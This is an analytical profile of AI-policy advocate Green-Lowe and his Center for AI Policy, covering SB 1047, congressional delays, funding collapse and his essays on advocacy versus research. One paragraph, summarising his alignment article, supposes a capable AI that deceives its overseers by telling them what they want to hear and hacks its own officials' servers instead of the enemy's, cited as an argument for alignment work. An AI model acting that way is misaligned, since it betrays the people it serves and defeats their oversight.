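Green-Lowe attended DEFCON, the hacker conference, in August 2024 and wrote two articles about what America would need to win an AI arms race. The first, *You Can't Win the AI Arms Race Without Better Cybersecurity* (2024), describes a $20 device for cloning key cards and a $120 USB drive that is advertised by its maker as able to take over a computer in seven seconds. He expected some models to use $1 billion worth of computing by the end of the year, which would make them valuable enough to justify a burglary. An intelligence officer told him that Chinese citizens working at American tech companies could not safely refuse an order to steal a model. He argued that there is little point in racing to invent each advance if China can copy it within months.

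He proposed a modest remedy, which would require the largest AI companies to report what, if anything, they were doing to improve their security. He admitted that the government might not know which upgrades were best.

Companies have a reason to put as little as possible in such reports. According to AEI, a conservative think tank, companies argue that they cannot share information about security flaws without liability protection, because customers, shareholders or a state attorney general might sue. Green-Lowe's rule would require companies to report something, but as a former plaintiff's lawyer, he would know how carefully their lawyers would word it.

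The federal government did take up AI and cybersecurity in 2026, though mainly because it was concerned about what AI could do to other people's computers. The Congressional Internet Caucus Academy's *AI Cybersecurity After the Executive Order* (2026) records an executive order on the subject dated 2 June. Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Fable, a slimmed-down version of Mythos that Anthropic had just released, and Anthropic disabled it worldwide. The government reversed its decision after 18 days. In July the White House set up a clearinghouse for vulnerabilities, run from the Treasury.

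The second article, *You Can't Win the AI Arms Race Without Better Alignment* (2024), responds to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who had argued that whoever led on superintelligence would have a decisive military advantage. Green-Lowe thought this argument assumed the superintelligence would obey. Developers correct today's models by having reviewers reward good answers, which works tolerably well while the reviewers are smarter than the model. He compared a more capable AI to a teenager who disagrees with his parents, tells them what they want to hear and then sneaks out of the house. If officials asked such a system to hack an enemy's servers, it might hack the officials' own servers instead.

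He concluded that it would not matter if China "beats" America to a misaligned AI, because such a weapon is like a missile that explodes on the launch pad. The comparison is a good argument against the idea that safety and national power are opposites, but it doesn't justify ignoring who builds such an AI first. A plague released by a Chinese AI would not stay in China, so by his own reasoning Americans should care a great deal whether China builds one. An AI also doesn't have to be fully aligned to be militarily useful, since a system that fails one time in twenty might still find flaws in an enemy's network.

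Opponents of regulation drew the opposite lesson from the race. RealClearPolicy's *Congress Missed Chance to Keep America Ahead in AI* (2025) credits America's lead to its freedom to innovate, and warns that a patchwork of rules from more than 1,000 state bills would hamper the industry just as DeepSeek was threatening it. This is a better argument against 50 different laws than against the single federal law CAIP mainly wanted, though Green-Lowe had also campaigned hard for a state bill.

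### The campaign for SB 1047

California's Senate Bill 1047 would have required companies that spent more than $100 million on training a model to adopt basic safety protocols and keep the ability to shut the model down. The legislature passed it in the summer of 2024, which left Governor Gavin Newsom to sign or veto it.

CAIP and four other groups, including the consumer organization Public Citizen, wrote to Newsom on 3 September. In their polite letter, *Governor Newsom Must Support SB 1047* (2024), they described the bill as "remarkably light-touch" and told him that the $100 million threshold would spare small start-ups.

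Three weeks later Green-Lowe was much blunter. Newsom had boasted of signing five other AI bills, and in *There's No Middle Ground for Gov. Newsom on AI Safety* (2024), Green-Lowe replied that none of them dealt with catastrophe. For example, he argued, punishing film producers who clone actors without permission does nothing to protect a reservoir or a power grid. This was a good point, but he also claimed that a veto would prove Newsom cared more about his Big Tech donors than about public safety.

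There were other reasons to oppose the bill, which divided AI researchers as well as companies and politicians (Carnegie Endowment, 2024). Industry groups had an obvious interest in opposing it, as Green-Lowe said of NetChoice, whose sponsors include Amazon, Google and Meta. But in its *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), NetChoice specifically objected that some of the bill's mandates went further than the European Union's AI Act.

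Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill regulated models by cost and size instead of actual risk. He argued that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it would apply strict standards to the most basic uses of a large model, even outside high-risk settings. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems were developing.

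Green-Lowe responded the next day, in *CAIP Condemns Governor Newsom's Veto of Critical AI Regulation Bill* (2024), that the veto "ignores the urgent need for proactive measures". But Newsom had explicitly endorsed proactive measures while rejecting this bill. Green-Lowe's better argument was that OpenAI itself could not rule out catastrophic harm from its latest model, o1-preview.

He answered one of Newsom's stated reasons two weeks later, in *Letter to the Editors of the Financial Times Re: SB 1047* (2024). He wrote that regulators cannot focus only on high-risk settings, because advanced AI is a general-purpose tool and a model built to translate documents could end up controlling the power grid. A rule about high-risk settings could still apply when someone connects the model to the grid, but it would do little about a model that breaks into the grid or one that a terrorist uses at home.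 He did not answer Newsom's point about small models, which applies even more strongly to CAIP's own 2025 bill, with its $1 billion threshold.

Green-Lowe had urged California to try again in the next session, and in 2025 it did with SB 53, which relied more on disclosure than the earlier bill. According to StateScoop, SB 53 set transparency and safety rules for some of the largest developers. Newsom signed it that September, which suggests that he could accept a law aimed at the biggest companies, despite what he had written about size.

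### Waiting for Congress, and for evidence

The Financial Times had suggested that lawmakers rework SB 1047's vague rules. Hodan Omaar (2024) of ITIF, a technology policy think tank, wrote to the paper that no amount of reworking would help, because legislators did not yet know how AI would cause harm in the real world. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), a statement by 17 authors, likewise held that more committal policies should have stronger evidence of risk behind them. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, noted that many people calling for such evidence were already skeptical of catastrophic risk.

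Green-Lowe replied on 3 December with "Finding the Evidence for Evidence-Based AI Regulations". He agreed that there was more science to do, but thought it was not too early to start collecting reports from AI developers. This is a strong answer to Omaar because developers hold much of the evidence, so a government that waits for proof before requiring any reports may wait indefinitely. The argument is a weaker defense of permits and shutdown powers, which commit a government to much more than collecting reports.

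*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) grew out of the expert effort that Newsom announced with his veto. It accepted prediction and historical experience as evidence, along with harms already observed.

Green-Lowe spent a year complaining that Congress studied AI instead of regulating it. In May 2024, after a year of hearings and forums, four senators led by Majority Leader Chuck Schumer published a 31-page plan for AI legislation. In *The Senate's AI Roadmap to Nowhere* (2024), Green-Lowe said that "the roadmap has no destination" because it urged committees to analyze risks and included no draft bill. According to CIO Dive, Schumer called the plan a foundation and said that Congress could not solve every problem at once. The plan did recommend spending at least $32 billion a year on non-defense AI innovation.

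He repeated the complaint in a January 2025 op-ed in The Hill, a newspaper widely read in Congress. A House task force had just published a 273-page report on AI, and the Center for AI Policy noted in its summary of the op-ed that the word "catastrophic" appears in the report only once, in a footnote. This suggests that the task force had other priorities, although word counts are a crude test because a report can discuss the same dangers in other terms.

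Green-Lowe's complaint about delay has held up well, because Congress has since been more active but has settled little. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state AI safety laws, as an opinion piece in The Hill recounts. In July 2026 Bullock called the proposed Great American AI Act the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it would override so many state laws. A policy manager at an advocacy group wrote a commentary in Fortune in August 2026 that still called for a federal framework.

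### Harsh to Altman, polite to Sacks

Three weeks before the op-ed, CAIP had praised the same House report. *CAIP Commends the Release of the Bipartisan AI Task Force's Landmark Report* thanked the two congressmen who led the task force, Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, for a thoughtful approach. It also said that more work was needed and that Congress, after two years of deliberation, should start acting decisively. The op-ed made much the same demand, but less warmly. The earlier statement was warmer because CAIP wanted further meetings with both men. Obernolte went on to co-sponsor the 2026 audit bill.

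Green-Lowe opens *Sam Altman's Dangerous and Unquenchable Craving for Power* (2024) by reminding readers that CAIP had repeatedly called Altman, the head of OpenAI, less public-spirited than he seems. CAIP had also sent a video billboard to the Democratic National Convention to criticize him for failing to replace safety engineers who quit. The title makes a claim about Altman's motives that is hard to prove, but later reporting gave it some support. According to Mother Jones (2026), two journalists spoke to more than 100 people about Altman, and most described an unrelenting drive for more power. Sue Yoon, a former OpenAI board member, offered the milder explanation that he could convince himself of his own changing sales pitches.

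Two months after the Altman article, President-elect Trump chose David Sacks, a technology investor, as his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. In a statement from the Center for AI Policy (2024), Green-Lowe called Sacks "experienced and thoughtful" and said he looked forward to working with him. He used similar terms to welcome Michael Kratsios, Trump's choice to direct the White House science office.

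The politeness had no visible effect on policy. Bullock writes that the administration spent months dismissing concerns about AI's national security risks and trying to override state safety laws, and changed course only after Mythos appeared. PYMNTS reported that Sacks has since left the post to co-chair a presidential advisory council.

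## The 2025 funding appeal, the forum essays, the closure and the move to MATS

In May 2025 Green-Lowe told readers of LessWrong and the EA Forum, the main discussion site for effective altruists, that CAIP would have to close within 30 days unless it found more money. It needed at least $1.6 million a year, or about $133,000 a month, mostly for the salaries and health insurance of ten people. It had about $150,000 in cash, enough for 34 days. He expected to lay everyone off at the end of May. After a full month's costs, CAIP would have about $17,000 left to pay for unused vacation and wind up the corporation.

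In 2024 several donors wrote six-figure checks after a half-hour Zoom call, and Green-Lowe sized his team on the assumption that such money would keep coming. Then funding fell by more than half. He listed eight funders who had turned CAIP down: the grantmakers Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy, Macroscopic Ventures and the Long-Term Future Fund, the fundraising platform Manifund, MIRI, the blogger Scott Alexander, and JueYan Zhang. By his account, none of them offered a specific criticism. They told him that they had more promising uses for the money, that politics no longer seemed an effective way to make AI safer, or that third parties had advised against CAIP. Someone from Manifund replied that it had not spoken with CAIP before, which is hard to reconcile with its place on the list.

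Green-Lowe saw no good way to shrink CAIP. Two lobbyists already covered 535 members of Congress and about 250 committees and subcommittees, and they needed policy experts and organizers to support them. He had tried offering lower salaries in 2024, but the candidates tended to have "serious and obvious problems". He still hoped for money from five sources, including the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which had funded CAIP before. But SFF would probably not pay until September or October, and even generous grants from all five would barely have covered the year.

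### What readers made of the appeal

One reader who knew little about CAIP warned others to think hard before giving. The reader argued that funders usually know more than the public about a prominent group and have good reasons to keep their criticism private. If all the major funders had declined to fund a group, it might well have a fault that outsiders couldn't see. The reader added that other advocacy groups were not in such trouble.

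This is a good reason for caution, but the eight refusals may not have been independent. Some of the funders relied on what third parties told them. If they consulted the same few people, a couple of lukewarm opinions could have produced most of the refusals.

Another reader thought about it overnight and gave $10,000. This donor thought that American regulation and international treaties were the best way to keep AI safe, and knew of only one other group that had written legislation. The donor also wondered why CAIP had waited to publish its case until it had a month of money left, and guessed that it had asked institutional funders first. Green-Lowe's account supports the guess, since he says their refusals surprised him.

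The delay made it almost impossible for ordinary donors to keep CAIP open. At CAIP's rate of spending, $10,000 lasted about two days. A third reader didn't want to give alone, because lobbying depends on long relationships and a donation would achieve little if CAIP closed anyway. Green-Lowe pointed this reader to Manifund, where CAIP would receive nothing unless it raised at least $50,000, enough to run for 11 days. Manifund's *Center for AI Policy* page lists two fundraisers, one for a three-month project on chemical and biological risks and one for CAIP's advocacy in 2025, and now shows a balance of zero.

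### Why good policies need salespeople

The appeal was the first of seven essays in *An Activist View of AI Governance*. The other six are mostly about how the movement as a whole spends its money. Green-Lowe wanted people who worry about AI to fund more advocacy and less research. He posted the series on both forums, with an introduction addressed to rationalists on one and to effective altruists on the other.

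The second essay explains why he thought research was not enough. He argued that a technique that makes AI more reliable will spread without much help because developers want reliable products, whereas supporters of a law that limits developers have to get it noticed and overcome the developers' lobbyists. He wrote the value of the movement's policy work as roughly Q × P, where Q is the quality of its ideas and P is the power of its advocacy, so better ideas change almost nothing when P is close to zero.

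He illustrated how little attention a policy proposal gets with the example of a congressional staffer who works 3,000 hours a year. If the staffer divides those hours evenly among six policy areas, 20 topics in each area and 25 proposals on each topic, each proposal gets one hour a year. He estimated that interruptions would reduce this to 20 or 30 minutes. By the same arithmetic, CAIP's quarterly half-hour meetings, which add up to two hours a year, would give its ideas several times the attention they could otherwise expect.

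If Q is negative in the formula because a law locks in bad rules, more power makes the outcome worse, which is why a funder might hesitate. The former colleague who later wrote about the closure similarly said that bad advocacy can turn an issue partisan or entrench a flawed law, whereas bad research usually wastes money.

### Three researchers for every advocate

The series depends heavily on the third essay's estimate of how many researchers and advocates work at American AI governance organizations. Green-Lowe went through the organizations' websites, with some help from LinkedIn, and sorted their staff by job title. A "fellow" or "policy analyst" counted as a researcher, and a "communications director" or "government relations associate" as an advocate. He divided managers and support staff according to what their organizations did. He left out technical researchers, government employees,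 and people who worked on recruitment or fundraising for the field. He found the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or 3.6 researchers for each advocate.

The ratio doesn't depend much on whom he left out. He excluded CAIP's ten staff because they were about to lose their jobs, and counting them all as advocates would lower it to 3.1. He also excluded the 22 people at Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI. Adding them as researchers, while still leaving out CAIP, would raise it to 4.0. He also allowed for researchers who do some advocacy. If they spend a tenth of their time on it and are half as effective as professionals, the ratio is about 2.8.

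Job titles are a bigger problem. The former CAIP colleague rarely met staffers, but he wrote reports that CAIP gave them at briefings, and he reasonably considered this work part of its advocacy. Someone with that job might count as a researcher under Green-Lowe's rule. Green-Lowe also kept his list semi-private out of respect for organizations that avoid publicity. He shared it case by case with people who gave their real names and explained their concerns. The former colleague still thought the true ratio was closer to five to one.

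Green-Lowe considered the ratio backwards because research helps only through the people who use it, just as a surveyor is valuable to a construction crew of 1,000 but nearly useless to a crew of two. He ranked work by its distance from the goal of changing developers' incentives. Passing a law changes them directly, lobbying for the law is one step away, and drafting it is two. Commenting on a policy idea is three steps away, and general theorizing is at least four. He wanted most people in AI governance to lobby and perhaps 10% or 20% to draft laws.

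A simple model with invented numbers supports him. Suppose 258 people work in the field, and each researcher makes every advocate 1% more effective. With 56 advocates and 202 researchers, the advocates accomplish as much as 169 would without research. With 129 of each, they accomplish as much as 295. However useful the research is, the best split never has fewer advocates than researchers, as long as research works only through advocates and each researcher adds the same benefit.

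His experience in Washington also suggested that the shortage was of basic rather than advanced knowledge. In December 2024, people in at least five congressional offices were very surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers. In April 2025, a district office director asked him for material explaining what a data center is.

The model leaves out time, though. Research keeps, so a young field might sensibly do most of it first and hire its advocates later.

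### Why not wait?

In the fourth essay, Green-Lowe agreed that a new field should begin with research but argued that AI governance had finished that stage. He thought people could conclude that the right amount of regulation was more than zero without knowing when superintelligence would arrive. He estimated that CAIP's policies would cost the government $60 million a year and the industry $1 billion. If they had a 0.1% chance of preventing a billion deaths, and each life is worth $1 million, the benefit would be $1 trillion. The 0.1% is an assumption, but even at a hundredth of that figure the benefit would exceed a year's costs. The harder question is whether a law might instead raise the risk, for instance by concentrating power in a few companies. He thought this unlikely, because a developer that can spend a billion dollars on computing can afford a million-dollar audit.

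He also disagreed with Anton Leicht, who had argued that a badly timed campaign can strengthen the opposition. If even California could not enact a fairly mild bill, politicians elsewhere might conclude that the case for safety laws was weak. Green-Lowe replied that the opposition would appear whenever a serious bill did, because Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon together employed 299 federal lobbyists in 2024 and at least one of them would notice the bill.

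A reader who worked in government relations objected to this count because outside lobbyists often have many clients, and several from one firm had represented both OpenAI and an AI safety group in the same year. Green-Lowe conceded that total spending would measure influence better, but he did not have the figures. He had meant the 299 only as the number of people in a position to spot a bill. The count is fine for that purpose, but it is a poor measure of how outmatched the safety groups were.

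Green-Lowe calculated that a bill introduced in May 2025 with massive support might produce working regulations by October 2027. That support did not exist and could take three years to build, so he thought 2030 was more realistic. Some of the forecasters he mentioned expected superintelligence in 2027 or 2028. If they were right, the campaign he wanted donors to fund would probably finish too late, unless a disaster made Congress move faster. His argument for starting immediately is therefore strongest for people who expect superintelligence in the 2030s.

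### Eleven orphans

The fifth essay lists eleven "orphaned" policies, which researchers had proposed but nobody, as far as he knew, had adequately developed and taken to decision-makers. In 2020, for example, the research group GovAI suggested that AI companies promise to share any enormous profits with the rest of humanity. It proposed brackets, like those for income tax, but nobody had written the clause that a company would put in its charter. Another proposal would assure AI companies that they could discuss safety standards without facing an antitrust case, but nobody had drafted the letter for a Justice Department official to sign.

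Green-Lowe thought drafting was useful partly because it exposed practical problems. When CAIP wrote its model bill, people kept asking which department would run the new office. CAIP spoke to staff at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the obvious candidate, and learned that the institute did not want to enforce anything.

One reader replied that a healthy pipeline should produce many more ideas than drafts, because some ideas turn out to be harmful or impractical. Of the eleven, the reader considered only three robustly good and important, and a fourth good but not urgent. Green-Lowe didn't object to having five or ten times as many ideas as drafts, but he did object to spending five or ten times as many hours on ideas, since having an idea should be quick and drafting a law is slow.

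That answers the reader, but several of his orphaned policies still needed research. CAIP never settled how much insurance a frontier developer should have to carry, and nobody had given him a concrete estimate of the cost of building tracking features into AI chips. A lobbyist can't answer these questions, so the list is a better argument for practical research than for less research.

### The people who give out the money

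In the last two essays, Green-Lowe tried to explain why funders kept paying for research. He looked up the grantmaking staff of Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic, the Long-Term Future Fund and SFF. He defined a political expert as someone with several years of full-time work in politics or government, including some experience of persuading people to adopt a position. He found one clear expert, five borderline cases whom he counted as half an expert each, and ten people with about a year's experience whom he counted as 15% each, for a total of five. He counted researchers in a similar way and got 19, or nearly four for every political expert.

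He suspected that grantmakers favored people like themselves. They consulted outsiders about politics, but he believed many of these advisers were new to Washington, and funders did not have to follow their advice. He sent the draft to all five organizations a week before he published it. Several corrected facts, but none gave him an explanation he found satisfactory. One grant manager warned that public complaints could make it harder to recruit the experts he wanted.

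The final essay criticizes how funders choose what to support. Green-Lowe had spent five years at HomeBase, an organization that ran yearly competitions for homelessness grants in about 30 counties. Applicants knew the scoring in advance. A housing program could earn up to eight points for providing as many apartments as it had pledged, and up to three for enrolling its clients in health insurance. The AI safety funders had nothing comparable. He asked how many bills Open Philanthropy thought CAIP should have edited for $2 million, and said if he had known the answer in 2023, he might have changed the work or turned it down.

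His proposal was fairly flexible, since a funder could ignore the score as long as it explained why in writing. But scoring suits apartment projects better than lobbying, because a meeting may lead nowhere, while an apartment houses someone. When a reader challenged his claim that AI governance offers almost no feedback, Green-Lowe admitted that he had spoken too loosely. He suggested counting meetings with politicians, favorable press mentions, endorsements that congressional offices quote, and edits to bills. CAIP would have done well on these measures, but a rival could do well on much of the list by booking many meetings. Even so, he could have used a written standard to see what he had failed to do.

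### Why the money stopped

CAIP did not raise enough money. It was still adding material to its website on 19 June 2025, and the former colleague announced the closure before California's legislature took its final vote on SB 53, which Newsom signed that September. CAIP therefore probably stopped work during the summer.

The colleague agreed with much of the series but put more of the blame on CAIP. When he started writing, he believed that funders were broadly opposed to advocacy. Several people who knew the funding world told him that CAIP's difficulties came mainly from its own shortcomings, and he partly came around to their view. Besides hiring hastily, he said, CAIP lacked a clear direction, and he wouldn't blame a funder for holding the early departure of two founding members against it. He still thought that funders set the bar for advocacy too high, and nobody he spoke to argued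 that CAIP had done more harm than good.

Funders were willing to support some advocacy. Open Philanthropy had recommended a large grant to Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Future of Life Institute had funded Encode, and SFF had supported several organizations. This suggests the funders objected to something about CAIP in particular. It may have been the management or, as some of CAIP's supporters suspected, its habit of talking openly about extinction. Americans for Responsible Innovation is easier to defend in public because it also works on present-day harms.

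Readers proposed other explanations. One suggested that funders who had invested in AI companies, or whose friends had, would be reluctant to pay for anything that slowed those companies down. That reader was not confident, and pointed out that Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, had helped to fund CAIP. Another mentioned press coverage that tied advocacy groups to their wealthy donors. Tax law also prevents many foundations from giving to a 501(c)(4) like CAIP.

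Most of these explanations do not fit the timing well. Tax law, informal procedures and grantmakers with research backgrounds already existed in 2024, when CAIP raised money easily. They help explain why advocacy gets a small share of the money, but not why CAIP lost more than half of its funding in a year. CAIP's reputation did change during that year, and some funders told Green-Lowe that they had lost faith in politics. The colleague's account therefore explains the fall better than the one in the sixth and seventh essays, though neither man knew what the third parties had said.

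A lukewarm reputation was probably more dangerous because there were so few grantmakers. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, wrote that perhaps 30 to 60 people worldwide did this work. Together they directed hundreds of millions of dollars a year as of March 2026, and he expected the total to pass $1 billion soon.

It is less clear that advocacy now gets a larger share. The former colleague's best guess in 2025 was 2.5% of about $800 million, or $20 million a year, and he thought the share could be anywhere from 1% to 15%. The same share of $1 billion would be $25 million, enough to run about fifteen organizations of CAIP's size. Advocates can also show donors a success. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* counts the campaign against a moratorium on state AI laws among the field's most influential work, and notes that it relied on philanthropic money. That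 campaign stopped a law, which is usually easier than passing one, so it supports Green-Lowe's general case for advocacy more than CAIP's strategy.

### Helping researchers at MATS

Green-Lowe is now a senior research manager at MATS, where he works with the kind of researchers he thought the field had too many of. He helps scholars find and pursue projects that suit their skills and interests, and he particularly enjoys helping them increase the impact of their research on policy and governance.

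The job fits the advice in his essays better than it first appears. He had urged researchers who would not become advocates to choose a specific policy, draft it, and get it to someone with the power to act. After four weeks of writing a paper, he said, they should spend 5% of that time, or eight hours, getting it to a decision-maker. Those who didn't know one should use the time to call colleagues or go to conferences until they did.
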